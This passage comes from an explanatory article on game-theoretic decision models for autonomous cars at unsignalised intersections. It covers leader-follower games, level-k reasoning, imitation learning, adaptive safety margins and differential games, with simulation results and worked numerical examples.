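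Modelling the cars in pairs keeps the calculation small. Each pairing has 16 × 16 = 256 combinations of plans, and a leader needs up to 16 more payoffs to find its best response, for a total of at most 272. One car among ten plays nine of these games, which takes fewer than 2,500 payoffs. A full game among ten cars would have 16¹⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion. Each additional car adds at most 272 payoffs to each car's calculation in the pairwise model, but multiplies the number of combinations by 16 in the full game.

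The computation for each car therefore grows linearly with the number of cars, and the total grows with the square of that number. Li and colleagues found that computing times at four-way and five-way crossings rose even more slowly as they added cars, probably because more of the cars were out of range of each other.

The simplification makes the leader's forecast less accurate, because the leader predicts what a follower would do if the two were alone, while the follower also has to deal with other cars. Li and colleagues argue that this rarely affects who goes first. A follower that would hold back for the leader alone will probably also hold back when there are other cars to consider. The opposite error mainly causes delay, since a leader may slow down for a follower that a third car is already blocking.

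### How random probing breaks a deadlock

When four cars arrive together, one on each arm of the intersection, they all brake because each is the follower of the car on its right. Once they have stopped, the same calculation keeps them waiting.

Human drivers usually break a deadlock when one of them edges forward, and the model includes a similar rule. The rule applies to the first car in each lane that has not yet left the intersection. If all these cars are standing and have just decided to stay put, each moves with a probability of 25%, using the smallest acceleration available. A car can't do this if it would hit one of the others, assuming they stay still.

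A probe at 2 m/s² carries the car 2 metres forward, which is four times the tolerance. The car is then clearly ahead by the distance rule, so it leads every other car and crosses. Li and colleagues show this with eight cars all going straight and with four all turning left. In both cases, one car probed and crossed first, and the others followed in clockwise order.

Trouble arises if more than one car moves in the same second. The chances follow from the 25%:

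| Cars waiting | Nobody moves | Exactly one moves | Two or more move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| 4 | 32% | 42% | 26% |
| 8 | 10% | 27% | 63% |

Two cars that move together don't necessarily collide, because their paths may not cross and either car may brake in time. But the risk rises quickly with the number of cars. A lower probability of moving would reduce this risk but lengthen the wait. With four cars and a probability of 5%, it would take a little over five seconds on average before anyone moved, compared with about one and a half seconds at 25%. The share of these first moves that involve several cars would fall from 38% to about 8%. The designer faces the same trade-off between crashes and waiting as in the mixed equilibrium of the chicken game, but here sets the probability directly.

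The deadlock test also uses information that a car on the road lacks. It checks the acceleration every car has chosen for the next second before letting any of them probe, which is easy in a simulator. A real car can see only that the others are standing still, and one of them may be about to move.

### Results in simulation

Li and colleagues tested the model on random intersections with three, four or five arms and with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 cars. They ran 100 simulations for each of these 15 combinations. The number of lanes and the angles between the arms varied. The cars started 10 to 28 metres from the intersection at 2 to 4 metres per second, and their destinations were random. A run succeeded if every car reached its destination within 60 seconds without a collision. If no cars collided but at least one didn't arrive in time, the run counted as a deadlock.

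With two or four cars at three-way and four-way crossings, all 400 runs succeeded. The true failure rate may not be zero, but a rate much above 0.75% would probably have produced at least one failure. With six cars at a four-way crossing, about 3% of runs failed, whereas the stop/go matrices of 2008 had left almost half in deadlock. With ten cars, more than 90% of runs still succeeded at three-way and four-way crossings. The success rate fell to 84% at five-way crossings, probably because more cars reach the intersection at the same time.

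When Li and colleagues watched the animations, they found that two or more cars probing at once had caused most of the collisions. Cars probe when it is unclear which should lead and which should follow, so the payoffs and the maximin rule seem to work fairly well as long as the roles are clear. When roles are unclear, real drivers also use eye contact and gestures, which the model leaves out.

With two or four cars, the average crossing time corresponded to level B of the American scale for traffic quality, which means an average delay of 10 to 15 seconds. With six to ten cars, it corresponded to level C, a delay of 15 to 25 seconds. The comparison understates the model's performance, because the scale measures only delay, while the simulated times also include what a car would need on an empty road.

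The evidence from real traffic is much thinner. Li and colleagues took scenes from a video of an intersection in Canmore, Alberta, started their simulated cars with the same positions and speeds, and compared what happened next. They show one scene with three cars and one with four, and judge the match satisfactory. But the intersection had traffic lights, and the comparison included only cars that could legally enter, either on green or to turn right. The lights had settled most conflicts between crossing roads, so the rule of the right, which produces the cycles, played little part.

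The leader-follower cars also meet cars that use level-k reasoning and ignore the leader's role, which tests how much the model depends on every car following the same rules.

### A robot car that always leads

An earlier model always makes the autonomous car the leader. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, observed that autonomous cars usually predict what other drivers will do and then keep out of their way, which makes them defensive and hard to read. In their model, the car instead plans for how the human will react to it, expecting, for example, that a driver will brake if it merges in front of them.

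The robot first needs an estimate of what the human wants. The researchers recorded people in a driving simulator and used inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a reward function from behaviour. For any plan u_R of the robot, the model then predicts the human's best response,

u_H\*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(u_R, u_H),

and the robot picks the plan that maximises its own reward R_R(u_R, u_H\*(u_R)).

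Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, gives three reasons for not solving the full game between the two drivers: it takes too much computation, people do not work out equilibria in everyday tasks, and it would be unclear which equilibrium to choose. The leader-follower version needs only one best response for each robot plan.

To improve a plan, the robot also has to know how a small change in it would shift the human's response. At the human's best response, the slope of R_H with respect to u_H is zero. Differentiating this condition gives

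du_H\*/du_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ × ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R.

In a toy example, the human chooses a speed h, the robot chooses a speed r, and the human's reward is R_H = −(h − 10)² − hr. The human likes to drive at 10 but dislikes it when both cars are fast. The second derivative in h is −2 and the mixed derivative is −1, so the formula gives −½, meaning the human slows down by half as much as the robot speeds up. Solving directly for the human's best speed gives h = 10 − r/2, which has the same slope.

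The follower here is a human who knows the robot's plan in advance, whereas the follower in Li and colleagues' model can't see the leader's action and prepares for the worst. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) explicitly call this knowledge "a priori" in a companion paper, *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*. Sadigh justifies the assumption by the short planning horizon, over which a driver may be able to extrapolate what the robot is doing.

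In the model of Li and colleagues, the leader usually crosses first. In the game of Sadigh and colleagues, leading means committing to a plan first, and the robot can use this to let the human go ahead. In their intersection scenario, the robot gets a reward if the human crosses first. It signals the human to go by backing up slightly, a behaviour that came from optimisation and was not explicitly programmed.

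Ten licensed drivers tried the system in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. At the intersection, significantly more drivers went first when the robot planned for them to do so than when it only tried to avoid collisions and drive fast. In another scenario, the robot merged in front of the drivers to slow them down, and they drove significantly slower. But they did not react exactly as the model predicted, because no real driver perfectly maximises the estimated reward function.

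### The objection to a fixed leader

The plan depends on the human driver accepting the follower's role. Sadigh concedes that the model would not work in adversarial situations, and that some drivers would not brake when a car merges in front of them. The early version also used a single reward function for all drivers.

In the companion paper, Sadigh and colleagues try to solve part of this problem by having the robot test the driver. At an intersection, the robot inches forward. An attentive driver should slow down, while a distracted one will not, and the robot uses the response to update its estimate of the driver's attentiveness. This is the same movement as the random probe in Li and colleagues' model, but here the robot chooses it to gain information.

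Researchers asked eight drivers either to watch the road or to play a game on a phone. The robot's average estimate of the probability that a driver was attentive was 66% for the attentive drivers and 34% for the distracted ones. Its estimates were better when it probed than when it only watched. But in some experiments the robot came dangerously close to the human's car, and there were collisions, which Sadigh blames on the reward function that was supposed to balance safety against progress.

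A deeper objection is that the human may also plan as a leader. Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020), in *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, list the work of Sadigh et al. among the approaches that assume everyone keeps to the specified roles. They argue that without direct communication and an agreed protocol, two vehicles have no practical way to assign these roles. They call it a conflict when the players disagree about who leads and therefore aim for different equilibria.

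They simulated a lane change to see how much this matters. One car tried to merge ahead of another, which preferred not to yield. The cars had at most 10 seconds, and a failed run was counted as taking all 10.

| Who the cars think is leading | Average time |
|---|---|
| Both agree that the merging car leads | 6.25 s |
| Both agree that the other car leads | 4.87 s |
| Each thinks that it leads itself | 9.89 s |
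| Each thinks that the other one leads | 10.0 s |

In a lane change, two cars that both acted as leaders almost never completed the manoeuvre safely, and two that both acted as followers never completed it at all. Even when the cars agreed on their roles, they could still collide if the car that had to yield started ahead of the merging one. The rule of giving way to the car on the right doesn't apply to lane changes, but the mismatch in roles is the same as at an intersection.

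Geary and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with cars that disagree about who leads. The cars can negotiate their roles before they play, or the designer can choose rewards that give the same equilibrium whichever car leads. One way to choose such rewards is to make the cars altruistic, so that each gives a weight α to the other's payoff and 1 − α to its own.

In the chicken table from the beginning, where the car that waits for the other loses 5, suppose that B gives A's payoff a weight of 0.8 and A gives B's payoff a weight of 0. If A goes first, B's adjusted payoff is 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1. If B goes first, it is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × (−5) = −4. B now prefers to let A go, so A crosses first regardless of which car believes it is leading. But if both cars have a weight of 0.8, each wants the other to go first and they are in conflict again, so altruism helps only if the cars have different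 weights.

Right-of-way rules take the place of a negotiation between the cars. In the model of Li and colleagues, the cars' positions on the road determine which one leads, so two cars that measure the same distances will agree on their roles. The leader still relies on the follower to give way, as the robot of Sadigh and colleagues does, but a human driver may not know the rule or may ignore it.

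A later model, in *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025), keeps the maximin follower but no longer assumes that roles are certain, so both cars may act as leaders or both as followers. Each car estimates the other's role from its behaviour. If a car starts with even odds and then sees braking that is four times as likely from a follower as from a leader, its estimate that the other car is a follower rises to 80%. Each car then tends to take the role opposite to the one it estimates for the other.

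The autonomous car uses this to plan movements that are likely to convince a human driver that the autonomous car is leading, while limiting the probability that the two cars come too close under either role. He and colleagues demonstrated this at a simulated intersection where the first car to reach a line 6.5 metres before the paths meet has the right of way.

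## Level-k reasoning: predicting how the other driver thinks

In a level-k model, a car has to work out how many steps of strategic reasoning the other driver uses, rather than whether that driver is leading or following, as in a leader-follower game.

Level-k reasoning comes from laboratory experiments. In 1995 the economist Rosemarie Nagel reported on a guessing game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who thinks the others pick at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. A player who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22, and one who expects them to pick 22 picks 15. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, but hardly anyone did so at first, and many guesses were near 33 and 22. In the same year, Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson classified players of games with small payoff tables by how they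 modelled the other players.

Later experiments suggest that people most often reason at level 1 or level 2. Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) therefore gave their simulated drivers only these two levels in *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network*.

Each extra step in the guessing game brings the player closer to the equilibrium. At a crossing, each extra step reverses the decision.

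### Levels 0, 1 and 2 at a crossing

*Game Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Interactions at Unsignalized Intersections* (Li, Kolmanovsky and colleagues, 2018) applies level-k reasoning to two vehicles at a crossing and uses it to build a controller for an autonomous vehicle. In their paper on leader-follower games, Li and colleagues extended this model to several cars as a competing method to their own.

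The chain of reasoning needs a starting rule. Here a level-0 car chooses the plan with the highest payoff for itself while treating all other cars as stationary obstacles. A car that is still approaching on the other road doesn't block the way, so the level-0 car drives on as if everyone will yield to it. It brakes only for a car that is already in its path. (This also makes it oddly timid behind a moving car, because it plans as if the car in front had stopped dead.)

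A level-k car chooses its best response to the plan that the other car would choose at the level below:

a₁(k) = the a that maximises R₁(a, a₂(k − 1)),

where R₁ is the payoff of car 1. In the chicken table from the beginning, this gives:

- A level-0 car goes.
- A level-1 car expects the other to go. Going would pay −100 and stopping −5, so it stops.
- A level-2 car expects the other to stop. Going pays 0 and stopping −6, so it goes.

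Level 3 would stop again, level 4 would go, and so on without end. What happens when two cars meet therefore depends only on whether their levels are odd or even:

| | B is level 0 | B is level 1 | B is level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A is level 0** | collision | A goes first | collision |
| **A is level 1** | B goes first | both wait | B goes first |
| **A is level 2** | collision | A goes first | collision |

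A car can be wrong about the other car's level and still act correctly. For example, a level-1 car mistakes a level-2 car for level 0, but stopping is the right response because level-0 and level-2 cars both go.

Even-level drivers thus act like the leader in a leader-follower game and odd-level drivers like the follower, but nothing ensures that two drivers who meet have different roles. One highway simulation in Li (2021), *Game-Theoretic and Set-Based Methods for Safe Autonomous Vehicles on Shared Roads*, a dissertation that continues this work, uses traffic with 10% level-0, 60% level-1 and 30% level-2 cars. If two cars from this mix met at the crossing and each chose once, both would go in 16% of meetings, both would wait in 36%, and exactly one would go in 48%. No mix of levels could raise the share in which exactly one goes above 50%. If the cars instead randomised as in the mixed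 equilibrium of the chicken game, exactly one would go in only 11% of meetings, but they would crash in only about 0.35%.

Moving cars face an easier problem than this because they can observe each other and revise their plans. Tian and colleagues simulated cars that choose a new plan four times a second. Each plan covers the next second and consists of four actions from a list of six: keep going, accelerate, slow down, brake hard, turn left or turn right. The scoring deducts 1,000 points for a predicted collision and 500 for leaving the road, and adds 5 for each metre closer to the target lane.

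One study tested three cars at a four-way crossing, a T-junction and a roundabout, from starting positions chosen to create conflicts. Three level-2 cars collided at all three intersections. Three level-1 cars got stuck at the T-junction because each yielded to the others. A level-2 car that met two level-1 cars got through all three intersections.

With random starting positions, even cars of the same level sometimes succeeded. Over 2,000 runs for each setting, cars succeeded less often as their number rose, and a level-2 car among other level-2 cars succeeded least often. Success rates were highest at roundabouts. Tian and colleagues deliberately kept the level-2 encounters in their traffic because a car that gambles on others yielding tests driving software more realistically than one that moves at random.

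### Estimating the other driver's level

An autonomous car can avoid being stuck with the wrong level if it estimates the other driver's level and responds to that. In the version by Li and colleagues, the ego vehicle, whose decision the program is computing, holds a probability for each of the levels 0, 1 and 2 for every other car. It repeats four steps each second:

1. It computes the acceleration that the other car would choose at each level.
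2. It observes the acceleration that the other car actually chose, and finds the level whose prediction came closest.
3. It adds ⅔ to the probability of that level, then divides all three probabilities by 1⅔ so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It computes the expected payoff of each of its own plans, weighting the levels by their probabilities, and carries out the first second of the best plan.

If all levels predict the same acceleration, the observation carries no information and the probabilities stay as they are.

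The third step amounts to keeping 60% of each old probability and giving the remaining 40 percentage points to the level that predicted best. Suppose the ego vehicle A starts with one third on each level for car B. At levels 0 and 2, B would accelerate at 2 m/s², and at level 1 it would brake at 4 m/s². B brakes at 2 m/s² in the first second and again in the second. Level 1 is off by 2 each time and the other levels by 4, so level 1 wins both rounds:

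| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After the first update | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| After the second update | 12% | 76% | 12% |

A now expects B to go with a probability of 12% + 12% = 24%. In the chicken table, going would pay A 0.24 × (−100) = −24 on average, and stopping would pay 0.24 × (−5) + 0.76 × (−6) = −5.76. So A keeps waiting, although it is fairly sure that B is cautious. Going pays only if the probability that B goes is below 6/101, or about 5.9%. After n seconds in which B behaves like a level-1 car, this probability is

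⅔ × 0.6ⁿ,

which is 8.6% after four seconds and 5.2% after five. A therefore goes after the fifth update. (With the payoffs that Li and colleagues use, which depend on positions and speeds, the moment would differ.)

A single contrary observation changes the estimate a lot. If B accelerates in the third second, the probability that it goes jumps from 24% to 54%. The jump is the same size whether the best-fitting prediction is nearly perfect or merely the least bad, whereas Bayes' rule would give a near-perfect match more weight. The method also cannot distinguish between levels 0 and 2 when they make the same prediction, but this seldom matters because the best response to both is to yield.

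The problem is harder when both cars run this program. Suppose they arrive together with the same even beliefs and use the chicken table. Both stop, and each detects that the other has stopped. After five updates, each car's program classifies the other as cautious, and both go in the same second. Each then detects the other moving, its estimate rises to 43%, and it brakes if there is still room. Four seconds later both are ready to try again. Estimation removes the mismatch between a fixed level and an unknown driver, but two identical cars still need some small difference, such as a better starting position for one of them, to stop making the same move at the same time.

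Larger groups also require much more computation, because the ego vehicle has to weigh every combination of the other cars' levels. With two other cars there are 3² = 9 combinations, and with nine there are 3⁹ = 19,683. Li and colleagues concede that the pairwise leader-follower model probably handles large numbers of cars better.

### When yielding looks like timidity

Li and colleagues put the two kinds of driver at the same intersection, a symmetrical four-way crossing that three cars approach from the same distance and at the same speed. Car 1 comes from the south and turns left, car 2 comes from the east and turns left, and car 3 comes from the north and goes straight. Under the right-of-way rules in the leader-follower model, car 3 leads both of the others, and car 2 leads car 1 because car 2 is on car 1's right.

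In the first run, car 1 followed these rules and the other two were adaptive level-k cars. Car 1 let both pass. While it waited, the estimated probability that it was a level-1 driver rose.

In the second run, the researchers swapped the models. Car 3 crossed first, as it should, while car 2 waited. Car 1, now the adaptive one, saw this and raised its estimate of the probability that car 2 was a level-1 driver. It then went ahead of car 2, which had the right of way. Car 2 waited a little longer, and there was no collision.

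Li later reported the adaptive car's estimates in a run of this kind. The car put the chances of car 3 being level 0 or level 2 at 50% each, so it yielded to car 3. It judged car 2 most likely to be level 1 and went ahead of it.

The adaptive car misread why car 2 braked. Car 2 was following a rule that required it to yield to car 3, and it would have gone ahead of car 1. None of the three levels describes such a driver, because at level 0 or level 2 car 2 would not have stopped for car 3, and at level 1 it would have yielded to both other cars. The model gives each driver a single degree of boldness towards all other cars, but right of way depends on which cars are meeting. Any car that stops for a good reason will therefore look timid to an adaptive car on another arm of the intersection.

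The mistake was harmless here because the leader-follower car recalculates every second and gave way once it had lost its turn. Li and colleagues cite the encounter as evidence that their cars claim their right of way when they can and adapt when another car takes it. The two simulated runs demonstrate the error but are too few to estimate how often it would lead to a crash. A human driver in the place of car 2 might already have started to move.

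### Training a fast copy of the model

Level-k reasoning needs a lot of computation because each level requires the one below. To find the level-2 decision of one car among four, a program must first compute the level-1 decisions of the other three, which depend on the level-0 decisions of all four. In the model of Tian and colleagues, each of these eight decisions requires searching 6⁴ = 1,296 plans, so a single car would have to evaluate about 10,000 plans four times a second. They wanted to simulate dozens of cars faster than this method allows.

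They therefore ran the searches in advance and trained a neural network to imitate the results. Given a traffic situation and a level, the network directly outputs the action the search would have found.

The simplest way to train such a network is to record many situations that arise while the search algorithm drives and teach the network to make the algorithm's choice in each. But the recordings contain only situations that a good driver gets into. A small mistake by the network puts the car in a slightly unfamiliar situation, where the next mistake is likely to be larger. Tian and colleagues saw this happen at a roundabout, where a car trained this way failed to turn far enough to get around the central island.

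They replaced the method with DAgger ("Dataset Aggregation"). In each round, the network itself drives the simulated cars. Whenever its choice differs from the search algorithm's, the program adds the situation and the algorithm's choice to the training data. The network then trains on the enlarged data before the next round. The data therefore include the awkward situations that the network's own mistakes produce. After this training, a car in a similar simulation got around the island.

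The final network made the same choice as the search in 98.3% of the training situations and 97.8% of new ones. At four decisions a second, each car would make a different choice about every 11 seconds, if the test situations are typical. Most of these differences are probably minor, such as accelerating a quarter of a second later, but some of the collisions in the simulated traffic could come from them rather than from the reasoning that the network imitates.

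### Simulated traffic as a test for driving software

Because the network was fast, Tian and colleagues could join intersections into larger layouts. They trained separate versions for the four-way crossing, the T-junction and the roundabout. Each car uses the version for the nearest intersection and considers only nearby cars. One example has 15 intersections and 30 cars, with half the cars at level 1 and half at level 2.

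This traffic is meant for testing driving software before it goes on the road, where proving its safety could take hundreds of millions of miles. As a demonstration, the researchers modelled part of Los Angeles with one four-way crossing, one roundabout and two T-junctions on about 560 metres of road. They sent a test car through it 2,000 times for each setting, with traffic made up of level-1 cars, level-2 cars or an even mix. A run counted as a collision if the test car hit another car or the edge of the road, and as a deadlock if the car avoided a collision but failed to get through within 300 seconds.

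The first of the two controllers they compared is an adaptive level-k car. Unlike the one by Li and colleagues, it responds to the single most likely level instead of averaging over all of them. It considers only levels 1 and 2, and its update raises the probability P of the better-fitting level to 0.4P + 0.6 before rescaling. If it starts at 50% for each level, one observation of level-1 behaviour raises level 1 to 0.8 and leaves level 2 at 0.5, which rescale to 62% and 38%. From then on it treats the other car as cautious.

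In the chicken table, a car that averaged over the levels would not go if there were a 38% risk that the other car would go too. The adaptive car of Tian and colleagues therefore accepts much more risk, though it can revise its choice after a quarter of a second. It can brake from its top speed of 5 metres per second (18 km/h) to a halt in one second and about 2.5 metres.

The second controller accelerates as much as it can unless the path of another car within a distance R crosses its own. In that case, it chooses the acceleration that will take it farthest from the nearest such car. R was initially 14 metres.

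The adaptive car did better overall. Its collisions and deadlocks increased with traffic, and both were rarest among level-1 cars and most frequent among level-2 cars. Its success rate per intersection came close to that of the best fixed-level pairings, a level-1 car among level-2 cars and a level-2 car among level-1 cars. Estimating the other cars' level thus gave the car most of the benefit of starting with the right level.

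The rule-based car had fewer collisions in very dense traffic than in moderate traffic, but only because it kept yielding and rarely got anywhere.

However, the comparison favours the adaptive car, because it assumes that every other driver is level 1 or level 2, which is always true in this simulation. The rule-based car does not have this advantage. A fairer test would include drivers who fit neither level, such as the one who waits for one neighbour but not for another.

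In one recorded failure, the adaptive car reached a roundabout at the same time as a level-1 car, and each yielded to the other. The adaptive car eventually went ahead, but too late to meet the time limit. Tian and colleagues suggest that a larger update step would help it recognise cautious drivers sooner, though it would also make the car quicker to misjudge a driver who hesitates briefly. In another failure, the rule-based car stopped inside a roundabout for a car that was still quite far away. A level-2 car on its left expected it to keep moving and hit it.

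The traffic can also help to tune a controller. Tian and colleagues varied R, with 15 other cars on the road, and gave each run a penalty of 10 for a collision, 5 for a deadlock or, if the car got through, 1/(v + 0.1), where v is its average speed in metres per second. At 2.4 metres per second this comes to 0.4. These are the results:

| Distance R | Among level-1 cars | Among level-2 or mixed cars |
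|---|---|---|
| 6 to 7.5 m | good, because the others yield | poor, with many collisions |
| 7.5 to 11 m | worst | worst |
| 11.5 to 13 m | good | good |
| above 13 m | many deadlocks | many deadlocks |

The middle range is worst because the car is neither clearly bold nor clearly cautious, so it gets in the way of both kinds of driver. The initial range of 14 metres was too cautious. The best range also depends on the penalties. Here one collision counts only as much as two deadlocks, which is far too lenient for a real road, and a heavier collision penalty could change the choice of R.

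### A safety margin that shrinks with confidence

An autonomous vehicle can misjudge the other driver's level or mispredict where that driver's car will be. Sankar and Han (2019), in *Adaptive Robust Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, add a safety margin for both errors. They tested the method on a motorway lane change, but it carries over to intersections because it changes only how the vehicle evaluates its plans.

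Their model has only levels 0 and 1, since level 2 behaves much like level 0. The margin around another car has two parts. One covers errors in the simplified model of how vehicles move, and it stays constant. The other covers uncertainty about the driver, and the car multiplies it by the probability that the driver is level 0:

margin = motion error + P(level 0) × driver error.

The autonomous car assumes that the other car could be anywhere within the margin and chooses the plan with the best result in the worst case. It begins by treating everyone as level 0, so the margin starts at its full size. If the motion error is 0.5 metres and the driver error is 2 metres, the margin starts at 2.5 metres. If the other driver then behaves cautiously and P(level 0) falls to 40%, the margin shrinks to 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.3 metres.

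In the simulation, an autonomous car on a three-lane motorway had to move into the next lane. All the human drivers were level 1, but the car did not know this. Sankar and Han compared their adaptive margin with no margin at all and with a margin that always stays at its full size:

| Method | Collisions | Lane changes completed |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 21% | 78% |
| Adaptive margin | 2% | 93% |
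| Full margin | 1% | 75% |

Assuming no run counts as both a crash and a lane change, the car with the full margin did neither in 24% of runs, compared with 5% for the adaptive margin. In an example run, the car with no margin completed the manoeuvre after 60 to 70 metres, the one with the adaptive margin after about 70, and the one with the full margin after 90 to 100.

The adaptive margin allowed many more completed lane changes with very little loss of safety. But the test favored it, because every driver was cautious and shrinking the margin was always justified. Drivers who seem cautious and then accelerate would be a harder test. An adaptive margin would not have corrected the mistake at the crossing either. As car 2 waited, the adaptive car became more confident that car 2 was timid, and the margin would have shrunk at exactly that time.

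A later controller by Li limits the risk more directly. It may choose a plan only if the probability of staying safe over the whole planning period is at least 1 − ε, where the designer sets ε. In the chicken table, with ε at 1%, a car could go only if the chance that the other car also goes were 1% or less, however much time going would save. The payoffs alone would allow 5.9%. With the update rule from the worked example, the other car would have to behave cautiously for nine seconds instead of five to bring the chance down to 1%. The limit is only as reliable as the probabilities that go into it, so it can still fail when none of the levels describes the other driver.

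### Reinforcement learning and tree search

For motorways, researchers have also produced level-k drivers through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A car that learns to drive among level-0 cars becomes level 1, and another that learns among level-1 cars becomes level 2. A practical advantage is that all the heavy computation happens before the car drives. But intersections produce far more different situations than motorways, so Tian and colleagues judged that reinforcement learning would take too much computation there and chose imitation learning instead.

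*Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses neural networks to learn such reasoning levels for motorway traffic, so that autonomous vehicles can be tested against many interacting drivers at once. *Act to Reason* (Köprülü and Yıldız, 2021) goes further by making the levels themselves the actions. Its driver learns which level to reason at in the current situation, rather than when to brake or accelerate, and so can be cautious at one moment and bold at the next. This removes the assumption that misled the adaptive car at the crossing, namely that each driver has a fixed level.

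Li notes in the dissertation that it is hard to see why learned policies choose an action, and that they come without a safety guarantee. *Scalable and Safe Multi-Agent Coordination with Reconstructed Level-k Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead combines level-k reasoning with a search run at decision time. Monte Carlo tree search samples sequences of moves and spends most of its computation on the promising ones. This version discards unsafe actions before evaluating them, and its computation grows linearly with the number of vehicles instead of exponentially.

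In tests at symmetrical intersections with several vehicles, where the cars' positions don't indicate who should go first, the method ran in real time without collisions. Discarding unsafe actions prevents crashes between bold cars, but it can't by itself make one of several cautious cars move, so level-k reasoning must still determine the crossing order.

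## Continuous speed control: a differential game with driving styles

So far the cars have chosen from short lists, such as stop or go, 16 acceleration plans or six manoeuvres. These lists contain few plans like braking gently for a moment and then easing off. In *Driving Conflict Resolution of Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2022), Hang, Huang and colleagues let each autonomous car choose its acceleration and steering at every moment. They also give each car a driving style, on the grounds that an ambulance and a school bus should not drive alike.

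### A game without a table

Suppose a car picks one of three accelerations every tenth of a second. Over two seconds, it has 3²⁰ possible plans, about 3.5 billion, and a payoff table would need a row for each. If the car can pick any acceleration at any time, it has infinitely many plans, so no table can list them.

A differential game replaces the table with formulas. Differential equations describe how the cars' positions and speeds change, and each car pays a running cost at every moment until a time limit T. A strategy is a whole path of accelerations and steering angles from time 0 to T. Car i's payoff is

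Pᵢ = constant − ∫₀ᵀ Jᵢ dt,

where Jᵢ is its running cost. The integral adds up the cost over time, so a cost of 2 per second for three seconds counts as 6. The definition of a Nash equilibrium stays the same, with whole paths in place of single actions.

Hang and colleagues describe each car with a bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. The state of a car is its speed v, the direction ψ in which its body points, and its position (X, Y). It controls its acceleration a and its front-wheel angle δ. The state changes at these rates:

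- speed: a
- direction: v tan β / l_r
- X: v cos(ψ + β) / cos β
- Y: v sin(ψ + β) / cos β

Here l_f and l_r are the distances from the centre of gravity to the front and rear axles, and β = arctan(l_r tan δ / (l_f + l_r)) is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves. If both distances are 1.4 metres, a car travelling at 5 metres per second with its front wheels held at 10° turns 18° per second, so a right-angled turn takes 5 seconds.

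### What each car pays for

The running cost has three safety terms and one for delay:

| Cost | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | 1 / (TTC² + ε), or 0 if the gap is not shrinking | closing in on the car in front |
| Crossing or merging car | 1 / ((TCP₁ − TCP₂)² + ε) | reaching the conflict point at the same time |
| Lane keeping | k_y Δy² + k_ψ Δψ² | being off-centre or pointing the wrong way |
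| Delay | k_e (v − v_max)² | driving below the maximum speed |

TTC is the time to collision, the gap to the car ahead divided by the closing speed. TCP is the time to the conflict point, a car's distance from that point divided by its current speed. The constant ε prevents division by zero, and the k's are fixed weights. None of the terms depends on who has right of way.

The driving style is a single number κ between 0 and 1, which Hang and colleagues call aggressiveness. It divides the weight between safety and delay:

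J = (1 − κ) × safety costs + κ × delay cost.

Suppose A is 20 metres from the conflict point and B is 24 metres away, both at 10 metres per second, so their TCPs are 2 and 2.4 seconds. B can hold its speed or slow to 8 metres per second, which would raise its TCP to 3 seconds. Let ε and k_e be 0.1 and the maximum speed 12 metres per second. If B holds its speed, its safety penalty is 1/(0.16 + 0.1) = 3.85 and its delay penalty is 0.4. If it slows down, the penalties are 0.91 and 1.6. B therefore slows down if κ is below 0.71 and holds its speed if κ is above that.

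The extremes of the scale are unusable. A car with κ = 1 ignores safety, and one with κ = 0 has no reason to move if standing still is safer.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Driving*, describes the differences between styles more specifically. Hang, Lv and colleagues (2020) found that aggressive drivers in recorded motorway traffic drove faster, accelerated harder and left less time between themselves and the car ahead. Their lane-change game has three styles (aggressive, normal and conservative) and counts ride comfort as well as safety and efficiency, whereas the intersection game leaves out comfort.

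### The leader and the two solutions

The Nash solution treats the cars alike. In the Stackelberg solution, the car with the smaller TCP leads. A car 20 metres away at 10 metres per second has a TCP of 2 seconds and leads a car 18 metres away at 8 metres per second, whose TCP is 2.25 seconds. If the second car speeds up to 10 metres per second, its TCP falls to 1.8 seconds and it becomes the leader, so the TCP rule rewards a car for accelerating towards the conflict. Under the distance rule of Li and colleagues, the nearer car would lead at either speed.

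To find the Nash equilibrium, Hang and colleagues use Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard tool for choosing a whole path at once. Each car gets a set of "shadow prices" ξ, which measure how much a small change in position or speed at a given moment would be worth to it over the rest of the trip. At every moment, the car chooses the control that maximises

ξ × (rate of change of the state) − J.

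The equations of motion run forward in time from the known starting positions, while the costate equations run backward from the final time. All the cars' equations must hold simultaneously because each car's cost depends on the other cars' positions.

The Stackelberg solution starts with the follower, whose optimality conditions determine the path it will take in response to any path of the leader. The leader's problem includes these conditions as constraints, which combines the two linked problems into one larger problem.

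The toy example from the section on leaders and followers shows the difference between a Nash equilibrium and a leader-follower solution, using single speeds instead of paths. One driver chooses speed h to minimize the cost (h − 10)² + hr, so the best response to the other car's speed r is h = 10 − r/2. Suppose the other car chooses r to minimize (r − 10)² + hr. In the Nash equilibrium, both cars play their best responses, which gives h = r ≈ 6.7 and a cost of about 55.6 each. If the second car leads, it substitutes h = 10 − r/2 into its own cost, which becomes r²/2 − 10r + 100, and picks r = 10. The follower then drives at 5. The leader's cost falls to 50 and the follower's rises to 75.

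### How fast the solver is

For the Nash equilibrium, the solver first plans each car's path as if the cars did not affect each other. It then corrects the paths by solving a series of simpler problems with linear motion and quadratic costs. The Stackelberg solver uses similar rounds of correction, and both converge after about five rounds.

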